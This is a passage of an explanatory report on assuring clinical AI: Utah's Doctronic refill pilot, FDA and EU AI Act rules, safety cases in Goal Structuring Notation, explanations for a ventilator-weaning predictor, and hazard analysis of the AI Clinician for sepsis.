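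Even so, 250 cases can reveal only fairly common problems. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, the first 250 would have a 78% chance of including none. The later sampling has a similar weakness. If the system made 10,000 renewals in a month and ten were dangerous, a 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time. Patients and pharmacists, who can refer any AI renewal to a doctor, would probably have to catch and report most of the rare failures.

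Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, when doctors still reviewed everything. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They wanted more information on the rest, which a second doctor then reviewed. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Doctors thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them.

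The 97% is biased in the system's favor, because only the disputed cases got a second opinion, which could raise agreement but not lower it. A second doctor might also have objected to some of the renewals that the first one approved. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a question it should have asked. The 91% would fall short of the standard set for either of the other two pilots, although their tasks differ. The State of Utah's slide deck *Healthcare AI* reports that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging, but two doctors who see the same incomplete history can make the same mistake.

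The state's early safety findings were reassuring but limited. About three months in, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious incidents, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers had found weaknesses that could be deliberately exploited. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

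Doctors' organisations objected to the programme. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of it only after its launch, called for its immediate suspension. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That answered the concern about the first stage, but that stage is meant to make the later ones possible. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

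Part of the dispute is about what patient information the chatbot can access. A doctor with the patient's record might see a recent blood test showing failing kidneys, which the patient may not think to mention. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* considered whether to make access to such records a condition of the pilot, and the state's slides list better access among the pilot's improvements. Access to records would help a patient with failing kidneys more than any explanation of the chatbot's decision.

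Explanations do have a role in the programme, since Doctronic agreed to log every decision point so that others can review the reasoning. An auditor can start from that log when a renewal goes wrong. Responsibility is less clear. Each prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, but the agreement protects that doctor from professional discipline for relying on the AI merely as the named prescriber. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* cites Michelle Mello of Stanford, who considers the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received.

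The Nolla pilot has a useful safeguard against a system that gets worse after approval. Reports of a severe adverse event or critical failure must reach regulators within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every prescription. A hospital could adopt the same rule for any autonomous system if it can learn about the failures. Learning about them gets harder as doctors review fewer cases. When no doctor examines a discharged patient, for example, the hospital may not hear about a missed cancer until it has spread.

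### The American test of independent review

US law makes the clinician's ability to check a recommendation decisive for some software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device, and so escapes FDA regulation as one, if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
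3. It gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on it.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026, making it more permissive than the 2022 version. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. The independent-review test remains, and the FDA advises developers to meet it by describing in plain language the intended patients, the required inputs, the software's logic, the data behind it and any validation results. Software for urgent decisions is less likely to qualify for the exemption, because clinicians have no time to review its recommendations.

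Much of that is transparency rather than an explanation of each output. The test also concerns what a clinician is able to review, so software can qualify for the exemption even if its users hardly ever check it. The doctors in the AI Clinician experiment seem to have paid little attention to its explanations.

Software that fails the test can still reach the market, but its maker generally has to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective. IDx-DR had to take that route because it analyses images. Under the law, a basis that clinicians can review can thus replace some of the evidence of performance, so the safety of this arrangement depends on how well clinicians review it.

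Doctronic's chatbot fits the exemption poorly because it deals directly with patients and is meant to act without a professional. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has nonetheless signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, which leaves Utah as the main regulator.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment under EU device law. Article 13 requires makers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may become risky and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe any features that help to explain an output,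 but only "where applicable". Article 13 therefore requires considerable transparency but does not clearly require an explanation of every decision. A separate article gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, but the uses it covers include emergency triage and not medical devices as such.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, detect malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The article does not require a clinician to approve each medical decision, so a hospital could probably comply by monitoring an autonomous system's results and keeping the ability to switch it off.

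Neither article binds makers of medical devices yet. Under the Act as passed in 2024, both would have applied from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the date to 2 August 2028. A further proposal, from December 2025, would move most of these requirements for medical devices into device law.

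When Article 14 does apply, hospitals may find it hard to detect a malfunction. Few physicians in the heart-sound trial remarked that the AI had got worse, even though they listened to every case. Someone who oversees an autonomous skin or eye service sees hardly any cases, and would need regular figures on missed disease to know when to stop it.

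## How explanations serve as evidence in an assurance case

Before a hospital lets software discharge patients or advise on ventilators, someone has to decide that the evidence for it is good enough. A trial result or a monitoring plan supports only part of the conclusion that the system is safe in that hospital. An assurance case explains how the pieces of evidence together support the whole conclusion. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, defines an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling argument", backed by evidence, that a system will work as intended for a stated use and setting. A safety case is an assurance case about safety.

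Explanations can be part of the evidence in an assurance case. When they are, engineers and assessors read them before the system treats anyone, to find out what the model has learned.

### Where safety cases came from

The British nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. According to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957 led to a licensing law that required them. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The public inquiry made 106 recommendations, and *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) notes that the first was to make operators submit a safety case for each installation. Britain's railways and armed forces adopted safety cases in the 1990s.

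Regulators used to tell operators which technical standards to meet. Under the new approach, an operator must identify what could go wrong, describe the controls and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and assessors challenge the argument. This suits new technology, for which nobody has yet written detailed rules.

Writing a safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. An official review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft severely criticised how its safety case was written and checked. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation based on safety cases works better than other kinds. Industries adopted them because it seemed sensible to write the reasoning down. Regulators certify airliners without safety cases, and accidents are extremely rare.

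*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* describes two NHS standards for health software, DCB0129 and DCB0160, that call for a clinical safety case. Lawton told the University of York that developers often bring him a system without a safety case and go away to get one when he asks to see it. He thinks they should build safety in from the start.

### Goal Structuring Notation

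Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at York in the early 1990s, represents the argument as a diagram. The table shows its elements, with an invented example about ventilators in a power cut.

| Element | Drawn as | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The unit's ventilators keep working through a power cut |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How smaller claims support a larger one | Argue separately about the time before and after the generator starts |
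| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Battery test report |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The setting, or a definition | The 12-bed unit at this hospital |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the authors don't support | Staff keep the ventilators plugged in |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for a claim or strategy | Past failures happened in both periods |

Arrows with solid heads point from a goal to what supports it. The main goal might point to "the batteries last 30 minutes" and "the generator starts within one minute", and each of those to a test report. Arrows with hollow heads attach contexts, assumptions and justifications. A small diamond under a goal means that the argument for it is unfinished. No goal may support itself, even through a chain of other goals.

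Whoever draws the diagram is claiming that the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one, and a reader may disagree. If the battery test used new batteries and the unit's batteries are six years old, a nurse can point to the circle where the evidence fails and trace which claims depended on it. SCSC states that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true.

### The argument for a weaning predictor

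Jia and colleagues wrote a partial safety case for the York-built predictor of readiness for weaning. This is the system whose explanations Lawton likes, not the one he keeps switching off. It uses MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. From 25 inputs, it predicts whether a patient will be ready for extubation within the next hour. An output above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. Lawton likes the one-hour horizon because it leaves a doctor time for further tests. None of the inputs measures coughing or secretions, so the model would miss Mrs A's problem, as the invented software did.

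The top goal is that the model meets its safety requirement, "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". The strategy is to argue for this through the stages of development, much like AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The data are complete, accurate, balanced, relevant and in the right format | None yet |
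| Choice of model | The choice weighs performance against explainability | Comparison of six models |
| Training | Training reflects the safety requirement | Influence functions, with more evidence needed |
| Testing | The software is built correctly | None yet |
| Testing | The model performs well | The same comparison of six models |
| Testing | Predictions depend on clinically relevant factors | Feature importance |
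| Testing | Predictions are robust | Counterfactuals for one patient, with more needed |

Explanations provide the evidence in three of the seven rows. Jia and colleagues left the rows on data and software open because their paper is about explanations, but a finished case would need evidence for both.

### The choice of an opaque model

Jia and colleagues argue that an interpretable model should be chosen over an opaque one if it performs about as well. They compared models by AUC, the measure the Michigan researchers used for Epic's sepsis model. Here, AUC is the chance that a model correctly ranks a patient who is ready above one who is not. A convolutional neural network scored 0.923, and logistic regression, the type of equation in Mrs A's example, scored 0.827. Out of 100 such pairs, the network would get about 8 wrong and the equation about 17.

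That difference is large enough to justify considering the opaque model, but opacity alone didn't produce it. An ordinary neural network scored 0.784, and a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, scored 0.748. Both did worse than a single decision tree (0.808) and logistic regression. A team that tried only those two opaque models would have had no reason to give up interpretability.

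The same figures are also used as evidence that the model performs well, which is a different claim. Beating five other models doesn't show that it is good enough. The researchers who tested IDx-DR set targets for sensitivity and specificity before their trial, whereas "timely" has no numerical target. AUC also summarises performance across all cut-offs, but a hospital would use only one. An assessor would want to know how often, at the cut-off of 0.5, the model calls a patient ready too soon.

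The score also may not show whether predictions come early enough. Yan Jia told the University of York that the algorithm learned from patients whom doctors had weaned successfully. Suppose a patient could have managed without the tube on Monday, but her doctors removed it on Tuesday. If the records define readiness by what the doctors did, a model that predicts she will be ready on Tuesday will score better than one that correctly predicts Monday.

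### Influence functions and failed extubations

Some patients in the records needed the breathing tube put back within 48 hours. Their doctors may have removed it too early, and a model trained on these cases might learn to repeat the mistake. Jia and colleagues therefore trained one network with the failed extubations and another without them. Overall accuracy differed only slightly. They then randomly picked one test case on which the networks disagreed. The network trained without the failed extubations predicted that the patient should stay on the ventilator, which matched the record, while the other predicted that the patient was ready to come off it.

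To investigate, they used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helped or harmed a particular prediction. The direct method would be to delete an example, retrain the network and look at the prediction again, but that means retraining once for every example. Influence functions approximate the result with calculus. They use the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is about a case. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss as low as possible. If one past patient counted for slightly more, the parameters would shift slightly, and so would the loss for the test patient:

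change in test loss = − (slope of test patient's loss) × (1 ÷ curvature of average loss) × (slope of past patient's loss)

Suppose a model has only one parameter. The past patient's slope is −2, so the model would fit that patient better if the parameter were higher. The test patient's slope is 3, so the model would fit the test patient better if the parameter were lower. If the curvature is 4, the test loss changes by −3 × ¼ × −2 = 1.5 per unit of weight added to the past patient. The test loss rises, so this past patient is a harmful example. In a real network, each slope is a list with one entry per parameter, and the curvature is a very large matrix.

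Three of the 15 most harmful examples for the chosen test case were failed extubations. Among the failed extubations with a large influence, more were harmful than helpful. Jia and colleagues excluded the failed extubations and cite this analysis to support the claim that their choice of trained model respects the safety requirement.

The evidence is weak. If the training data had the 10 to 20% failure rate that Hughes and colleagues report, 15 examples chosen at random would include 1.5 to 3 failures on average. The analysis also covers only one test case. Counting how often each network wrongly predicted readiness across all the test patients would be more convincing.

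Leaving out the failures may still have been the right decision, but it means the network is trained without any examples of patients who seemed ready and then got worse. Jia and colleagues could instead have kept these patients and labelled them as not ready.

### Feature importance and weaning checklists

Jia and colleagues used DeepLIFT to support the claim that predictions depend on clinically relevant factors. DeepLIFT compares a patient with a reference case, measures how the activity of each unit in the network differs between the two, and uses these differences to score each input's contribution. They preferred it to methods that use only slopes, because a slope can be zero where the output has levelled off, even if the input matters a great deal.

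The sedation score ranked first when averaged over all the records, followed by the share of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator's mode, the peak airway pressure and PEEP. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. The ranking fits a published weaning checklist, which begins with the patient being "cooperative and pain free" and also covers oxygen and PEEP. The clinicians the team consulted also agreed with the ranking.

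The agreement between the model's feature ranking and clinical expectation is useful evidence against gross faults. If ethnicity had ranked near the top, the developers would have had to find out why before continuing. But the evidence is weaker than it looks because its sources are not independent. The model learned from doctors' decisions, and those doctors probably applied criteria much like the checklist's. If doctors habitually wait too long to remove the tube from drowsy patients who could breathe without it, the model, the checklist and the consulted clinicians could all give sedation too much weight, and the ranking would still look right. Clinicians also disagree about how best to wean patients, so "clinical expectation" is a loose standard.

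The ventilator's mode deserves more suspicion than it got, because staff choose the mode and may change it when they already think the patient is nearly ready to come off the ventilator. The network could then score well by detecting the doctors' plans, much as Epic's sepsis model seems to have picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. An assessor who saw the mode ranked third could test for this by scoring the network only on the hours before staff changed it. Jia and colleagues report no such test, but their ranking gives an assessor reason to ask for one.

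The ranking also depends on the reference case, which here was an imaginary patient with the lowest recorded value of every input. An input may therefore rank high partly because most patients' values are far above the minimum.

### What the counterfactuals show

For the robustness claim, Jia and colleagues examined the case of a 78-year-old woman whom the model recommended keeping on the ventilator, with an output of 0.93. They used DiCE, a program that generates several altered versions of a patient's data, each of which would change the prediction. It looks for versions that are close to the original, change few inputs, use possible values and differ from one another. The table lists the inputs that changed in at least one version, and a dash means no change.

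| Input | Patient | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEEP | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Spontaneous breathing trial | No result | Completed | Completed | Completed |
| Ventilator mode | CMV/Assist/AutoFlow | PCV+ | SIMV/PSV | SIMV/PSV |
| Oxygen in supplied air | 100% | – | 40% | – |
| Patient's own breaths per minute | 0 | – | 24 | – |
| Total breaths per minute | 24 | 26 | – | – |
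| Arterial oxygen pressure | 124 | 108 | 118 | – |
| Oxygen saturation | 98% | – | – | 96% |
| Breath size (ml) | 541 | – | – | 560 |
| Mean airway pressure | 14 | – | 10 | – |
| Sedation score | −1 | – | 0 | – |
| Heart rate | 119 | – | 110 | – |
| Model's output | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

Versions A and C change five inputs and version B changes nine. Jia and colleagues take the minimum of five as a sign of robustness for this patient, since it is harder to make a model give a wrong answer if more inputs have to change first. They acknowledge that one patient can't establish the model's robustness in general, and they mark the goal as unfinished in the diagram. For another patient, with an output of 0.52, one small change might be enough to alter the model's answer.

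Even for this patient, five is only the smallest number of changes among three versions, and a smaller set may exist. In all three versions, PEEP is lower, the breathing trial has been completed and the ventilator mode is different. The other changes in A and C are small, and some of them, such as faster breathing and less oxygen in the blood, would normally count against extubation. The three shared changes might be enough to reverse the prediction, and the team could check this in minutes. If they are enough, the prediction depends on two ventilator settings that staff choose and a test whose timing they decide.

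A count also ignores the size of each change, so an extra 19 ml of breath counts as much as a drop from 100% to 40% oxygen. Jia and colleagues suggest basing a robustness score on the distance between the original patient and the altered one instead. However, a greater distance isn't always better, because even a model that gave every patient the same answer would be perfectly robust.

The table is more useful for finding faults. Versions A and C still receive pure oxygen and take no breaths of their own, yet they are recorded as having completed a trial of breathing unaided. The model would classify both as ready for extubation, although doctors don't normally extubate a patient who needs pure oxygen. Such a contradictory record may never occur in practice, so this doesn't prove that the model would make the mistake with a real patient. But it gives an assessor good reason to test the model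 on real patients who need a lot of oxygen.

The breathing trial causes a further problem if a doctor reads the table as a list of things to do. She can lower PEEP or change the mode, but she can't set the trial to "completed". She can only start one, in which the patient breathes with little or no help, and wait for the result. If the patient passes, she will probably be considering extubation anyway. Passing isn't conclusive either. Kuo, Chiu and colleagues report in *Improvement in the Prediction of Ventilator Weaning Outcomes* that 25 to 40% of patients pass a trial and still fail to wean.

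### Assessors and bedside clinicians

Jia and colleagues match different explanations to different readers. Developers use influence functions during training. Developers, regulators, hospital managers and insurers all read the overall feature ranking and the counterfactuals before deployment. Clinicians and patients would see explanations of individual predictions once the system is in use.

An assessor who finds an explanation strange can spend a week investigating it. She can, for example, run the model on every patient in the database who needed pure oxygen, and advise against approval until the developers fix any faults she finds. A doctor at the bedside has one patient and little time. She can reject a prediction if its explanation looks odd, but she can't tell whether the oddity is specific to this patient or comes from a fault that affects hundreds. An explanation with imperfect fidelity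 is also less dangerous before deployment, because an assessor can treat it as a hypothesis to test against data.

Assessors may see only the patients and methods that the developers chose to show, and a sensible-looking bar chart can reassure them as easily as it reassures a cardiologist. The experiments on advice with explanations tested clinicians, so they don't show how well assessors find faults. A regulator could test this by giving its assessors models with deliberate faults, such as one that relies almost entirely on the ventilator's mode.

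The safety argument rightly omits Lawton's statement that explanations make him far more likely to trust the predictor. Jia and colleagues write that demonstrating a valid clinical association "does not entail trust", and they leave trust outside the scope of their paper. The claim of a valid clinical association concerns the factors the model generally uses, so a regulator could accept it while Mrs A's doctor sensibly refused to follow today's prediction.

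Jia and colleagues also conclude that explanation methods are "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety". An explanation describes what the model does, but somebody with clinical knowledge still has to judge whether the model ought to do it. Researchers haven't agreed on how to evaluate explanation methods, which weakens any claim that a team chose the right one. Jia and colleagues say their evidence would not justify using the model on patients, and that clinical trials will often be necessary. Developers would also have to produce new explanations after every update, because the old ones describe a model that is no longer in use.

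*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes a larger role for explanations, using them at five points from the first search for hazards to monitoring after release. They would fill a gap in the two NHS standards, which don't define how a safety case should show what an AI model has learned. One proposed check is whether individual explanations match clinical expectations, which could miss a shared error in the same way as the weaning checklist. Monitoring is a more promising use. If a model's most important inputs change over several months although nobody has updated it, the patients or the record-keeping have probably changed, and the hospital should test the model's performance again. Gigiu illustrates the scheme only with a simulated sepsis alarm.

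### Arguing that a model is interpretable enough

The weaning argument uses explanations to support claims about the model. A hospital might also need to show that the explanations themselves are adequate for the people who will use them. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a template for this in GSN. Its top goal is that a given model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The author of a case fills in the model, the kind of interpretability and the context, and then argues for three things:

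- **Right method:** the explanation covers what the reader needs to understand, and is faithful enough to the model.
- **Right context:** it reaches the right audience, at the right time and in a setting where they can use it.
- **Right format:** that audience can understand it.

When explanations are needed depends on the system. Ward and Habli suggest that a diagnostic tool may have to provide a clinician with an explanation for every prediction, while a self-driving car may only have to provide one after an incident. By the same reasoning, software that discharges patients without review mainly needs to provide explanations for whoever investigates a missed cancer.

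Ward and Habli's worked example is a Google DeepMind system that reads retinal scans. One neural network turns the scan into a tissue map, and another uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Both networks are opaque, but eye specialists can compare the map with the scan. Ward and Habli argue that the method is right because the two steps resemble how specialists work. They also consider the context right because the map appears in the clinic alongside each diagnosis, and the format right because specialists already know how to read such maps.

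The argument about fidelity is convincing as far as it goes, since the map is what the diagnosing network receives. A specialist who sees fluid mapped in the wrong place has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. But if the map is correct and the diagnosis is wrong, she can't use the map to find out why. The evidence for the audience and the format is weaker, because the circles in the diagram refer only to the system's structure and the map, not to any test of whether specialists catch more errors with the map.

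Ward and Habli ask for evidence that explanations satisfy their audience, are faithful and contain the most relevant information. They also warn that faithful explanations can mislead. An explanation may not capture cause and effect, several different explanations may fit the model equally well, and a small change in the input may greatly change the explanation.

For the weaning predictor, the pattern would require separate arguments for assessors and clinicians. A table of 25 inputs and three altered patients may suit an assessor with a week to study it, but a doctor on a night shift would need something much shorter, and within the hour that the prediction covers. For clinicians, the pattern should also include the claim that doctors who see the explanation reject more of the model's wrong predictions without rejecting more of its right ones. An experiment with deliberate errors could provide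 evidence for this claim. The Michigan heatmaps would have given it little support, although they were faithful and appeared alongside the prediction.

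## How an assurance case can document when clinicians should rely on a system

A hospital could accept every claim in the weaning argument and still not know whether its doctors should follow the predictions, because the claims are about the model. Whether a doctor should rely on the model also depends on the patient, what the doctor can observe that isn't in the model's inputs, and how the doctor tends to respond when a prediction is wrong.

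Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe a dilemma for systems that only give advice. The system adds little if clinicians work out their own answer every time, but nobody checks the advice if they accept it blindly. Clinicians can usually do something in between, such as forming a quick view and using the advice to catch their own slips. Engineers still can't assure the software in isolation, because "the system being assured now includes the clinician".

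Besides addressing the model's safety, an argument for reliance must therefore specify the intended patients and users, list the system's known failures, and report how clinicians respond to its correct and incorrect advice. It must also set conditions for overriding the system or switching it off, and name the findings that would justify reopening the case. In practice, a system can easily be used on patients it was not intended for. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging*, guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, includes a case of misdiagnosis in children when AI was operating outside its intended use.

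### The six stages of AMLAS

York's method for building a safety case around a machine-learning model is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, introduced it, and Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its use so far. It has six stages, shown here for software that sorts photographs of moles:

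1. **Scoping.** Engineers start from the dangers of the whole service, such as a missed melanoma, and decide which safety requirements fall to the model.
2. **Requirements.** They turn these into targets that they can measure, such as the largest acceptable share of missed melanomas.
3. **Data.** They set standards for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data. For example, at least three experts might have to check each photograph and label it cancerous if in doubt.
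4. **Learning.** They train the model and record the reasons for their design choices.
5. **Verification.** They test the model against the targets, using data that played no part in training.
6. **Deployment.** They test it on the clinic's own equipment and plan how to monitor it.

Each stage has a GSN template, which the engineers fill in for their own system. They carry out the stages alongside normal development and return to an earlier stage whenever a later one exposes a problem in it.

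Developers seem most likely to cut corners on scoping and requirements. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, took two manufacturers through AMLAS in a series of workshops. One manufacturer's software reads mammograms, and the other's predicts which patients will need unplanned hospital care. Both manufacturers judged their models' safety mostly by performance figures, without tracing those figures back to specific dangers to patients. The second wanted an AUC above 0.80, the same kind of ranking score that Jia and colleagues used to compare weaning models, but a model could meet that target and still regularly miss one type of patient.

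AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, so Paterson and colleagues recommend combining it with guidance on the wider system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes an argument that covers the whole system.

### Four hazards in the treatment of sepsis

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which learned from old records to recommend doses of fluid and vasopressors. They drew on clinical experts and published research to define four choices that are dangerous for most patients, two involving too little treatment and two involving too much. They couldn't require the system to be right 95% of the time, because doctors disagree about the right doses.

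They then looked for these choices in MIMIC-III, the database also used for the weaning predictor. In the table, a decision point is a moment in a patient's record when someone had to choose doses. Blood pressure is the mean arterial pressure in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

| Hazard | Patient's condition | Dangerous choice | Decision points with this condition | Clinicians made the dangerous choice |
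|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| B | Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum dose of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C | Blood pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| D | Blood pressure of 75 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated and central venous pressure of 15 or more | Maximum dose of fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

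Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made at least one of these choices 21,489 times, or 2.2%. (The four rows add up to 1,000 more than that, presumably because some decisions fell under two hazards.) The original AI Clinician recommended such a choice 20,079 times, about 7% less often. It did better than the clinicians on hazards A, B and D, but the difference on hazard C was not statistically significant.

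Festor and colleagues then retrained the system. Its original reward depended only on survival, and they added a 30-point penalty for every decision in the records that met one of the four hazards. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error. The retrained system recommended 18,929 unsafe choices, 12% fewer than the clinicians made. It also recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, perhaps because it had learned not to leave low blood pressure untreated.

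A penalty discourages unsafe choices but doesn't rule them out. The AI Clinician scores each dose for a group of similar patients. Suppose a dose involved one of the hazards for 40% of the patients in a group who received it, making the average penalty 12 points. The software would switch to the next-best dose if that dose had scored only 8 points lower before the penalty, but would keep recommending the unsafe one if the gap was 20 points. This may partly explain why the penalty removed only about 6% of the original system's unsafe recommendations.

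A hospital could be stricter and use a simple rule to withhold any recommendation that meets one of the four hazards, all of which a computer can check from the patient's measurements and the proposed dose. Festor and colleagues mention constraints that block actions in this way, but they tested only the penalty. A rule would also be easier to rely on, because a doctor could know that the software will never suggest the maximum vasopressor dose for a patient whose blood pressure is already above 95, whereas the retraining only makes that suggestion less frequent.

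### What the sepsis records cannot show

Festor and colleagues counted unsafe choices in the records they had used for training, and counted only the hazards they had penalised. The fall from 20,079 to 18,929 unsafe choices therefore shows that the penalty changed the system in the intended direction, but not how often the system would recommend something dangerous for new patients, let alone patients in another hospital.

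Some of the clinicians' "unsafe" choices were probably sensible. Festor and colleagues used SHAP to find out which patients received them, and for hazard A these patients tended to be less ill. Their doctors may have knowingly tolerated a low blood pressure. The records probably also include some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, although the team tried to exclude them. Other patients probably had bleeding around the brain and can need unusually high blood pressure. If many of the 21,489 choices were reasonable, the comparison makes the software look better than it should, and the penalty trained it to avoid some good decisions along with the bad ones.

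The study also can't show whether patients would do better. Nobody received the recommended doses, so the team estimated their value from the outcomes of patients whose doctors had chosen the treatment themselves. By this estimate, retraining lowered the system's score from 99.5 to 90, while the clinicians scored 0. Festor and colleagues take this to mean that the extra safety reduced performance only slightly. They also note that the estimate depends on the reward they chose, and they did not assess how patients fared after safe and unsafe decisions.

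AMLAS was also not a natural fit, because it mainly addresses supervised learning, in which engineers can compare each answer with a known label. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, explain that a system like the AI Clinician needs a different approach because its safety depends on whole sequences of actions. Their version of AMLAS replaces the fixed datasets with plans for training, testing and verification. Habli and colleagues noticed in 2020 that the AI Clinician ignores a patient's earlier states when it chooses a dose, so it could recommend sudden changes in vasopressors. None of the four hazards covers a sudden change, since each concerns the dose at a single moment.

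Finally, the analysis does not measure what doctors would do with the recommendations. The physicians on the simulated ward allowed 17% of unsafe doses. If doctors did the same with the retrained system, they would follow unsafe recommendations in about 3 of every 1,000 cases, compared with 22 unsafe choices per 1,000 by the clinicians in the records. This comparison is much too favourable to the software. Doctors would probably be less alert on a real ward, where unsafe advice would be rarer, and a doctor who rejects the software's dose can still choose an unsafe one herself. To claim that reliance is safe, a hospital would have to measure how often doctors using the software choose an unsafe dose.

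### Interviews about an autonomous insulin pump

The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* describes a project that looked for hazards in the work around a machine rather than in the machine itself. For one part of the project, reported in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people: four former intensive care patients, 13 staff from an English hospital, five technology developers and four regulators.

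The interviews concerned a 68-year-old patient with diabetes and sepsis who needs insulin through a drip. At present, a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand, starts the pump and adjusts it as blood sugar results come in. The imagined autonomous pump would measure blood sugar continuously and adjust the dose on its own, within preset limits.

An intensive care nurse doubted that this would save more than a few seconds. The nurse already checks the pumps while assessing the patient, and said that in such decisions "sometimes it isn't just numbers". If the pump never needs adjusting, a nurse may have fewer chances to notice that a patient looks worse. Other staff worried that colleagues would become complacent or lose the skills they need to take over when a pump fails.

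One member of staff asked at what point the pump should stop increasing the insulin rate and alert staff. Suppose the pump has reached 4 ml an hour, the usual maximum, and the patient's blood sugar is still very high 15 minutes later. The pump could go to 6, 8 or 12 ml, but the insulin might not be reaching the patient at all. Staff wanted alerts for such situations, but people working in intensive care may already hear more than 1,000 alarms in a shift, so an alert doesn't guarantee that anyone responds. Sujan (2019) also identifies the handover between clinicians and AI as a likely source of problems.

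The interviews are useful for deciding what to test, but they can't show how common these problems would be because the pump was imaginary. For example, a claim that nurses can safely take over from the pump needs evidence of how long they take to notice a wrong dose during an ordinary busy shift, and whether they still know how to correct it.

### Explanations in NHS safety files

English hospitals can already record such evidence in the safety files that two NHS standards call for. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to organisations that deploy the software. Both call for a clinical safety case, a hazard log (a list of dangers and the controls for each) and continued monitoring. Gigiu's five checkpoints would add explanations to these files.

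| Checkpoint | Evidence from explanations | File |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Overall ranking of inputs and checks for bias | Hazard log |
| Validation and verification | Explanations of individual cases, and counterfactuals | Clinical risk management file |
| Clinical evaluation | Clinicians' reviews of whether they can understand and use the explanations | Clinical evaluation report |
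| Risk control | Summary that links the findings to the remaining risks | Clinical safety case |
| Monitoring after release | Changes in explanations over time | Surveillance plan and reports |

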